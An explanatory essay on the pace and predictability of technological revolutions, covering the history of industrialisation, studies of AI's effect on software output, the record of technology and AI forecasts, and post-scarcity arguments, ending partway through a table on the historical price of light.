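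Growth was slow because the Industrial Revolution began in a small part of the economy. Cotton mills and ironworks expanded quickly, but most people still worked in farming, building and trades that had changed little. If a tenth of an economy grows by 7 percent a year and the rest by 1 percent, the whole grows by only 1.6 percent. These figures are compatible with Hanson's claim that industry brought a much faster growth mode than farming, but they imply that the acceleration took generations.

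Workers waited even longer to benefit. Robert Allen, another economic historian, found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Most of the difference went to profits. He called the period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described English working-class life in the 1840s. From 1840 to 1900, wages rose faster than output per worker. Allen argues that the new machinery needed a lot of capital, which was scarce and so earned high returns, and that these profits eventually financed enough investment to raise wages. The size of the gap is uncertain, since Gregory Clark's estimates show larger wage gains. Even so, someone who began work in 1780 could have spent a whole career in the Industrial Revolution without becoming much better off.

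In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez divides each revolution into two periods with a crisis between them. During installation, investors pour money into new industries and infrastructure until speculation ends in a crash. Governments and firms then reform their institutions, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy during deployment. British investors, for instance, bid up railway shares in the 1840s and lost heavily when prices collapsed, but the lines they had paid for stayed in use and served the boom that followed.

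Perez dates the beginnings of five technological revolutions to 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971. The intervals of 58, 46, 33 and 63 years are too irregular to predict when the next one will begin, and she chose the dates with hindsight. She also regards AI as part of the information revolution that began with the microprocessor in 1971, rather than a new one. Her sequence is more useful for interpreting a crash in the price of AI companies. On her account, such a crash would be normal in the middle of a revolution, so it would not show that the technology had failed.

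### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can control, and that institutions will largely determine how fast it changes the world. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

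Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages. Researchers first invent methods, such as a new way to train language models. Developers then turn the methods into applications for particular jobs. Finally, people and organisations adopt the applications and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed, so invention can be fast while adoption is slow. According to one summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, results on exams and benchmarks track progress in methods but predict economic impact poorly. A model may pass a bar exam while a law firm still lacks a product it trusts with clients' files.

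The essay gives most weight to work in which mistakes are dangerous, where it claims adoption lags "decades behind innovation". Organisations that use statistical models for such work mostly rely on regression, a technique far older than modern AI, applied to a small number of hand-picked facts. They are cautious partly because nobody can test a complicated model under every condition in which it will be used. The medical software company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. It was much simpler than current AI systems, so its failure is weak evidence about what they can do, but it helps explain why a hospital would want to test any new system for a long time before relying on it.

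The two sides have since moved closer. In November 2025 Kapoor and several co-authors published *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. According to an abstract of the joint article, AI would have an economic impact comparable to the internet's but would still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029. The article also called for measures to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

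A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a revised position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation. They describe advanced AI as transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and want early warning of recursive self-improvement. But they still think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities will.

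The larger revision concerns the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues place their view between two others. Technological determinists, among whom they count many heads of AI companies, expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Defenders of the status quo treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want technology to fit them. In medicine, for example, a determinist predicts rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and a defender of the status quo replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow but ask how to make them faster, perhaps by replacing some tests on patients with computer simulations.

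Allowing that regulators can shorten trials makes the position more reasonable but harder to use as a forecast. The pace of change then depends partly on what regulators decide, so past delays are a less reliable guide. Electrification took forty years partly because few people were trying to speed up the rebuilding of factories across a whole economy.

### From more code to more software

Programming is the best place to look for a gap between what AI can do and what people get from it, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record almost everything they do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They covered three generations of AI tools. The first completes lines as a programmer types, the second edits code under supervision, and the third works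 alone until a task is done. The researchers compared each user with a similar developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because other developers in the same year might have been using AI privately.

| Activity | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files edited | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
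| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

The number of commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. This is the weak-link argument applied to a single trade. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI's output and human effort. With that value, if code and human effort start out equally important at some stage, even an unlimited supply of code raises that stage's output by only 26 percent.

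They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not, and a larger share of them failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to discover them, and the data fit either explanation.

A count of releases probably understates the gain. A team that releases a new version every month may keep that schedule and put twice as much into each version. Demirer and colleagues had only indirect measures of quality, and their data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses.

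He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, examined that kind of software at one company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 before the target was set. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

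AI caused only part of this rise. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with coworkers who did not use it in the same month, and estimated that it had raised output by 46 percent. The gain was about 12 percent when a developer first used the tools and grew with further use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. This difference may exist because the most productive developers used AI more.

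Two of the findings resemble the history of electrification. AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories the company had created since 2022, but in older ones the estimated gain was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Like the owners of old mills, the developers gained least where they had to fit the new technology into an existing structure. The company also had to reorganise, because each reviewer now had twice as many pull requests to handle. It responded by automating much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent.

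The company did not reverse more of its changes afterwards, which is reassuring, although reversals are a crude measure of quality. But Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found from the records of 718 firms that AI agents, the more independent kind of coding tool, led to longer reviews and more requests for revision. The gains in coding at those firms also did not fully carry through to software output.

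All three studies support the claim that better tools raise final output by less than they raise the output of a single task. They give much less support to the idea that the delay must last decades. Within months, the company that He and colleagues studied changed how it reviewed code, and AI did much of the new reviewing.

### Whether an AI revolution would have to wait

AI has some advantages over the electric motor. People could try ChatGPT on computers and phones they already owned, without putting up a new building. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39 percent of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Neither the personal computer nor the internet had spread so quickly. By the end of 2024, AI was helping programmers write about a third of new software functions in the United States,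 according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

First use is a weak measure of adoption, however. By that measure, a mill that did no more than put a motor in its basement in 1895 had adopted electricity. Bick and his colleagues estimated that generative AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours in 2024. According to the Utrecht article, beginners used AI most, but only experienced programmers became more productive.

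A more important difference is that AI can do some of the work of adoption. Electrification depended on engineers and architects learning a new kind of design, and each lesson spread slowly from site to site. An AI system that learned how to connect itself to one hospital's records could pass the method to every copy at once. It could also rewrite old software, train staff and check other systems' work, as the AI reviewers did at He and colleagues' company. New firms might organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from older ones, so the revolution could spread before every existing organisation had changed.

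This reply is stronger where the obstacle is a shortage of skill than where people have to give permission. If a medical regulator requires two years of data on patients, a more intelligent applicant will still need two years to collect them, unless someone changes the rule or finds another way to show that the drug is safe. Old information systems may also be harder to replace than old machines. David pointed out that a firm's data and procedures do not wear out, so wear never forces its managers to replace them.

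*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the blog Technologik, explores how far AI could bypass people. Suppose someone asks an AI system to develop and produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It pays a second system to build a data centre, which pays a third to mine the metals, which pays a fourth to build a power plant. This economy could grow very fast without waiting for human customers, but it would still need land, permits, electricity and evidence that the cure worked. The essay forecasts very high economic growth eventually, but describes super-exponential growth in the wider economy as unlikely within this decade.

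Proponents of an intelligence explosion can accept all of this, because AI systems that took over AI research could improve one another while hospitals and law firms carried on much as before. A technology must spread widely to change how most people live, but it may shift power before then. The United States used atomic bombs in war less than three years after physicists achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, long before nuclear power supplied any household with electricity. A laboratory with far more capable AI than anyone else might gain a similar advantage before most people had changed how they work.

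Laboratories depend on the wider economy for money and equipment, as *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out. Training the best models takes enormous computing power, which customers have to pay for in the long run. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that he could not order a trillion dollars' worth of computing for 2027 on the assumption that revenue would keep growing tenfold each year, because the company would go bankrupt if it grew only fivefold. Slow adoption could therefore hold back AI research by limiting the chips that laboratories can afford. But investors have been willing to pay for computing power well before the revenue arrives. Slow adoption would be a serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion that needed several rounds of new data centres, but a much smaller one if the explosion ran its course in a year on existing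 hardware.

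## The argument that the form of a revolution cannot be known in advance

Proponents of an intelligence explosion and believers in slow diffusion both use the past to predict how the next revolution will unfold. A more radical criticism of both is that people who live before a revolution may have no way to know what form it will take, because it depends on discoveries nobody has made and uses nobody has thought of.

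### Popper's argument from future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the argument its most general form in *The Poverty of Historicism*, a series of articles from 1944 and 1945 that became a book in 1957. "Historicism" was his word for the belief that social scientists can discover laws of historical development and use them to foretell the future, as he thought Marxists claimed to do. The articles criticised historicism as a poor method. In the book's preface he added what he regarded as a refutation:

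1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. It follows that there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicists aim at such a science, so their project fails.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Anyone who could predict the next century's science in full would already possess it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain his prediction, he has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and in doing so he invents the wheel. Popper thought the same held for calculating machines and whole societies, because working out their own future results would mean already having them.

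The third step claims more than the first two support. If knowledge influences history strongly but not completely, some of history may still be predictable. Popper conceded that the argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, and he accepted that economists can predict what would happen under stated conditions. Some defenders of Marx similarly argue that he described tendencies that were not inevitable, so he was not a historicist. Mises Wire, an economics site, mentions this view but sets it aside. Chalmers could defend his argument for superintelligence in the same way, because he made an exception for anything that stops capable systems from using their abilities.

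### Rates, costs and limits

Predicting what people will discover is different from predicting how fast a technology will improve. In 1975 nobody knew how to make the chips of 2005, but engineers who extended Moore's law had a fair idea of how many transistors those chips would hold. François Lafond, in *Forecasting Technological Progress*, brings together a decade of research on statistical models of this kind. One of the simplest treats the cost C of a technology as a random walk with a downward drift:

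log C(t+1) = log C(t) − μ + ε.

Here μ is the average yearly fall in log C and ε is a random shock with a standard deviation of s. Over T years the shocks partly cancel, so the typical error in log C grows only as s√T. If μ is 0.10 and s is 0.15, the model predicts that after twenty years the cost will be about 14 percent of its starting level, with roughly a two-thirds chance that it will lie between 7 and 26 percent. The calculation requires no knowledge of the inventions that will bring the cost down.

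Scientists can also know some limits on machines before anyone builds them. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the temperatures between which a heat engine works limit its efficiency. This limit applied to turbines and diesel engines that nobody had yet invented. Popper did not object to such predictions, because he thought every law of nature amounts to a statement that something cannot happen.

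Popper objected to extrapolating trends for a different reason. In a passage quoted on the blog Farnam Street, he wrote that watching one caterpillar develop, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. Biologists can predict it only because they have seen other caterpillars do so. Human history has happened once, so a trend in it is not a law, and Popper warned that a trend lasting thousands of years might change within a decade. The population curve of 1960 did almost exactly that. The War on the Rocks article *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* defends such curves as useful for estimating rough ranges, but cautions that different families of technology may follow different curves. A revolution often involves a move from one family to another.

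The singularity hypothesis is mainly a claim about a rate, so Popper's five steps do not refute it, but they do explain why its central quantity is so hard to measure. Economists can estimate how quickly ideas become harder to find (β in the growth equation) only from ideas people have already found, so they have to assume that undiscovered ideas are similar.

### Vinge's horizon

Popper's barrier to prediction moves forward with time, since people in 1800 could not foresee the science of 1900 either. Vinge placed the barrier at a single event, the arrival of minds greater than human ones, whose decisions people could not predict. He was willing to extrapolate up to that point, and based his forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years largely on what he called the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in computer hardware.

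Vinge nevertheless makes predictions about what lies beyond the horizon. In the abstract of his essay, he predicts that the human era will end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrives, and he also expects much faster progress. But if nobody can predict anything beyond the horizon, nobody can predict faster progress, human extinction or an age of plenty. A slow and uneventful century would be as consistent with the theory as explosive progress. Anyone who accepts this strict version of the theory has to give up describing the singularity, along with most of the reasons for thinking it would be a break in history.

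A weaker version avoids this difficulty. A spectator who cannot predict a single move by Deep Blue can still predict that it will beat an amateur, because the spectator knows the program's aim and the rules do not change during the game. Physical laws would constrain superhuman minds much as the rules constrain a chess program, so people might predict some things that such minds could or could not do. But people may not know these minds' aims, which would make their choices much harder to predict. A forecaster could then argue that advanced machines would be able to produce almost everything cheaply, but would need a separate argument that they would produce it for people.

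If nobody can know the form of the next revolution, critics of the singularity hypothesis also have no grounds for expecting it to be gradual.

### Uses that inventors missed

Popper and Vinge argue from general principles, while the economist Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, argues from cases in which an invention worked but its makers or the experts of the time failed to see what it was for.

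| Invention | What people first expected | What it became |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | A pump for flooded mines | Power for factories, railways and ships |
| Telephone | An improvement to the telegraph, for business messages | A means of everyday conversation |
| Radio | Private messages where wires could not go, as between ships | Public broadcasting |
| Transistor | Better hearing aids | The basic component of computers |
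| Computer | Rapid calculation for a few scientists and data offices | A machine for almost any kind of office work |
| Laser | Nothing of interest to a telephone company | Long-distance communication, surgery, cutting and printing |

Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because light had never mattered to telephony. Lasers were of little use for carrying calls until engineers had good optical fibres, which did not exist when the first lasers appeared. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000. To foresee this, the lawyers would have had to predict good optical fibres as well as understand the laser.

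Early versions can also mislead people because they are poor. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a huge room. Rosenberg thinks the head of IBM may have been right that few customers would want such a machine, but the IBM head did not foresee how small, cheap and reliable its successors would be. People also tend to see a new technology as a supplement to the old one. In the 1830s and 1840s they thought of railways as feeders for the canals, useful where the ground was too rough to dig.

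Rosenberg calls such a state "ignorance" rather than uncertainty, because decision-makers lack even rough probabilities for the possible outcomes. One of his cases also weakens the reply that rates and limits are easier to predict than uses, because the failed forecast was of a physical quantity. In 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, so the committee's figure was almost forty times too high.

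Rosenberg acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal, and he chose his cases from the most important innovations of the modern era. Almost any list of great successes will include many that surpassed early expectations. A list of disappointments would include nuclear power, whose promoters promised very cheap electricity.

Rosenberg's cases also concern only part of a revolution's form. They show that people often misjudge where a technology will matter and who will gain from it, but he was willing to generalise about speed. He argued that people need a very long time to fully exploit a radically new technology, and he suggested in the mid-1990s that the computer's greatest economic benefits might still lie ahead. American productivity growth did accelerate over the following decade. It is therefore possible to doubt that anyone can foresee a technology's uses and still make a reasonable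 forecast of its pace.

### The record of technology forecasts

Several researchers have counted how many old forecasts came true. The best-known set is by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, who in 1967 listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one. The experts judged that about 45 percent had come true, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

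The judges gave high marks to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and low ones to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. They also gave high marks to the forecast that lasers would have many uses, including communication, cutting and welding. Only a few years after the first laser, Kahn and Wiener had foreseen much of what Bell's lawyers had missed. But Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates that the hundred innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share of the innovations to come true.

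Albright found that about 80 percent of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. He suggested that computing had steady trends that were already visible in 1967. The economist John Kay (1998) observes in *the future is not what it used to be* that forecasters who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and medicine would have expected far more change than occurred. Electronics was the one large area where they would have expected too little.

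Later studies used larger samples or stricter rules. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) drew on a project that examined 300 forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extended the same method to economics, population and other subjects. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), ten senior US Army scientists scored 81 predictions about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The predictions came from five works of the 1990s and 2000, one of them a novel.

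| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Experts rated it a good prediction that had come true | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 | up to 10 | Event came close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | (same set) | 11 or more | Event came close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | Event came close to the predicted date | 35% (technology alone: 37%) |
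| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | A working system existed anywhere by 2020 | 76% (average score) |

Much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent comes from the definition of success. Fye and colleagues, like Mullins, allowed an error of up to 30 percent of the forecast's length, so an event predicted for twenty years ahead had to happen within six years of the predicted date. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. A weapon that arrived ten years early still counted, as did one that no army had bought if a prototype had passed its tests. Their result shows that forecasters were good at naming feasible machines, but it is much weaker evidence that they could predict when those machines would appear or how many people would use them.

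The choice of documents also matters. Mullins used the same 30 percent rule as Fye and colleagues but found a much higher success rate for long-range technology forecasts. She could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts she wanted to check.

Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. In Mullins's sample, 48 percent of forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded, compared with 16 percent of those from expert panels, though all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. Fye and colleagues found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

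Errors of form are harder to count, but they seem to be more common. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Mullins likewise found that only 18 percent of economic forecasts succeeded, the lowest rate of any subject. A revolution consists largely of technology's effects, so forecasters who predict devices well may not predict revolutions well.

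These success rates do not account for inventions that forecasters failed to mention. A forecaster who correctly predicted ten minor gadgets but missed the internet would score 100 percent. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

### Kurzweil's dated predictions

Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to check than most because he attaches dates to them. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he described the world of 2009 in detail. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the description into 172 predictions and recruited volunteers to rate them. In one group, 42 percent of the ratings were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. A second group was harsher, with 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct.

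Part of the disagreement comes from vague wording. A commenter on Armstrong's article pointed out that Kurzweil and his judges may also divide the text differently, so one failed idea could count as one mistake or four. Armstrong considered even 30 percent much better than chance for such specific claims, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. In a follow-up, 34 volunteers rated 105 of them, and about half of the ratings were "false", with another 15 percent "weakly false". Translation apps and live captions did arrive, though only shortly before his deadline. Some of the errors may have been only about timing. Others were about which technology would be used. Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to be common in computer circuits by 2019, but manufacturers still used silicon. This kind of mistake is to be expected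 if Popper is right, since Kurzweil had extended a trend and then guessed which invention would continue it.

A prediction can also come true for an unrelated reason. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings would be remote by 2019. This did not happen until the next year, when a pandemic closed offices.

### Forecasts of AI since 2025

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of progress with what various groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

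| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
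| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about the two tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He explains that AI began to improve faster in 2024 and that, unsure whether this would last, he often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one. Other forecasters may have made the same compromise, in which case their errors share a cause and the five missed forecasts are much weaker evidence than five independent misses would be. Some people expected too much progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives a preliminary count that puts progress in AI at roughly 75 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.

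Outright sceptics have also made inaccurate forecasts. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Dan Luu checked the forecasts of a prominent critic who in 2024 called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose by 22 percent in both 2024 and 2025. In 2022, Luu had reviewed the predictions of futurists, including Kurzweil, and found that their reasoning was generally as poor as their results.

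Most of the errors in Todd's review concern timing, since forecasters expected the same achievements, only later. Mathematics is partly an exception. Todd gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027, in part because he thought original discovery might be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers. That was a mistake about form, because it concerned which abilities would arrive together. Forecasters did well on economic effects, which are another aspect of form. Most of them, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd finds no large effect on either.

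Forecasters have done best with steady trends, especially in computing. That is of limited help to anyone who expects a trend to accelerate sharply or break. Wise found that Americans who predicted that the status quo would continue were wrong about as often as those who predicted change, so forecasting no change is not necessarily safer.

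## The promise of a world without scarcity

Many forecasts of the next revolution also describe life after it. The most hopeful describe post-scarcity, in which goods are so cheap that work becomes optional. A liberal economist, an anarchist, a communist and the heads of several AI companies have all expressed this hope. They disagree about who should own the machines, but their economic reasoning is similar.

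### Keynes's forecast for 2030

The British economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) early in the Great Depression, when many people thought the age of rapid progress was over. He predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. That requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year, so Keynes was forecasting a century of ordinary growth without acceleration. He also thought that within his lifetime farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took.

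More income would solve what Keynes called the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, only if people's needs were limited. He called a need absolute if people feel it whatever their neighbours have, and relative if satisfying it makes them feel superior to others. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then prefer to spend their energy on other things.

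Keynes believed that evolution had fitted people for the struggle to make a living, and that most would be unhappy with nothing to do. He therefore suggested sharing the remaining work as widely as possible, perhaps through three-hour shifts and a fifteen-hour week. People remember the essay mainly for the fifteen-hour week, often as an estimate of how much work would still be necessary, but he offered it more as a remedy for idleness. Incomes have since risen roughly as he forecast, while working hours have fallen much less.

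### Automatic factories

Keynes expected better machines to help workers produce more. In *Towards a Liberatory Technology* (1965), the American anarchist Murray Bookchin argued that machines could now replace most workers. He included the essay in his book *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971).

One of his examples was a Ford plant in Cleveland, where about 300 workers had turned rough castings into engines. An automated line did the job in under fifteen minutes, with a few people watching the control panels. In areas such as West Virginia, coal mining employment had fallen to about a third of its 1948 level, while new machinery had nearly doubled output per miner. Total output must therefore have fallen by about a third, so machines can't have caused all the job losses.

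Bookchin also expected machines to make and repair most other machines. Automatic plants would produce small "packaged" factories, and maintenance would involve little more than replacing faulty parts. He knew that labour was still cheaper than machinery in many industries, and blamed the profit motive for the delay in automating them.

Bookchin wanted abundance for a political purpose. He thought past revolutions had failed because ordinary people had to go back to work, which left power to professional politicians. With enough free time, he believed, people could govern themselves through local assemblies. He also expected them to want fewer, better-made things once they were free of advertising and fashion, so his idea of post-scarcity depends on lower demand as well as greater supply.

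The engineer K. Eric Drexler applied the idea of self-building factories to molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described "replicating assemblers", tiny machines that would join molecules into products, including more assemblers. Because they could copy themselves, equipment would soon become plentiful. If a set of machines could copy itself in a month, one set would become about a thousand in ten months and a million in twenty.

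Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter from a later book that Drexler co-wrote, estimates such a factory's costs. Per kilogram of product, energy would cost about a dollar and simple chemicals tens of cents, at the prices of the time. Each kilogram of equipment might cost a few dollars but would make thousands of kilograms of goods, and the plant would need hardly any workers. Its products could be "as inexpensive as potatoes". The estimate leaves out design, regulation and insurance, because these depend on people's tastes and laws. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, cites a slightly different estimate from Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems*, with raw materials costing more than energy.

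These figures describe a design, since nobody has built such a factory. Drexler later wrote that molecular manufacturing was taboo in the United States for a decade because people had misread his book. He renewed the forecast in *Radical Abundance* (2013), which imagines solar panels as cheap as cardboard.

### Bastani's "extreme supply"

In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British writer Aaron Bastani combines automation, solar power, gene editing, laboratory-grown food and asteroid mining in a single forecast. He generalises from digital music, where recording a song costs money but each further copy costs almost nothing. Bastani expects the same to happen with energy, labour, food, health care and raw materials, and calls this condition "extreme supply". In his forecast, metals from asteroids would keep the Earth's finite minerals from limiting production.

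Bastani calls the result communism because he thinks businesses struggle to profit from goods that can be copied for free. Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of making one more unit. If that cost is close to zero, a firm cannot recover what it spent on development unless it keeps competitors out, for example with patents. A critical review in UnHerd quotes his conclusion that capitalism's worst flaw is "its inability to accept natural abundance", and answers that capitalist companies produced most of the wonders in the book. *Aaron Bastani, ‘Fully Automated Luxury Communism’*, a more academic review, points out that Bastani offers no theory of power or class struggle.

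### The heads of AI companies

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the five to ten years after AI surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He writes more about disease and poverty than about cheap consumer goods. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, with half of the growth coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology.

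Amodei calculates that such growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. From his starting figure of about $2,000, income would reach $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. The region would come close to China's level only at the end of that period, or later if its population kept growing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei describes the earlier essay as suggesting sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, and no longer limits this to poor countries.

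Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave more emphasis to machines that build machines in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). People might have to make the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. Those robots could then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Altman also expects automated data-centre construction to lower the cost of intelligence to nearly that of electricity. He accepts that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports, but thinks people will gain new abilities and better goods just as quickly.

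Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, said at an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that work would be optional within ten to twenty years. He compared it to growing vegetables for pleasure when one could buy them. He also expected money to become irrelevant eventually, though energy and matter would still be limited. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he predicted that robots would outnumber people and satisfy all human needs.

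### The argument they share

Keynes needed only steady growth. The later writers rely on a stronger argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Human labour is the main cost of most goods, once one counts the labour that went into their parts, machines and energy.
2. Machines can do this labour.
3. Machines can also build other machines and supply the energy to run them.
4. Prices will therefore fall towards the cost of raw materials.

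An example with invented figures shows why the third step matters. Suppose that 60 percent of the price of every good pays wages, 35 percent pays for machines, parts and energy, and 5 percent goes to the owners of land and minerals. If nearly free machines replace workers only in the final stage of production, the price falls to 40 percent of its old level. But the machines, parts and energy are goods too, with the same breakdown of costs. If machines replace workers at every stage, the new price p, as a share of the old one, is

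p = 0.05 + 0.35p,

which gives p ≈ 0.08. Goods become thirteen times cheaper instead of two and a half times.

The price in this example now covers only land and minerals. It can fall further only if products use less of them or new supplies appear, which is why Bastani turns to asteroid mining. The argument also assumes that the owners of the machines pass their savings on to buyers. Competition would force them to, but a monopolist could keep prices high.

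### The price of light

*Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* (1996), by the economist William Nordhaus, provides the best historical evidence that a price can fall this far. The price of light can be compared fairly across thousands of years because the lumen measures the output of both a wood fire and an electric bulb. Nordhaus burned firewood, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the light with a light meter.

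The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* converts his results into the amount of light that 60 hours of work would provide. The table expresses each amount as the time a modern bulb would take to produce it.

| Source of light | Light from 60 hours of work |
|---|---|
| Wood fire, prehistoric | 54 minutes |
| Tallow candles, 18th century | about 10 hours |
| Carbon filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
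| Tungsten filament bulb, 1920 | 5 months |
| Electric bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

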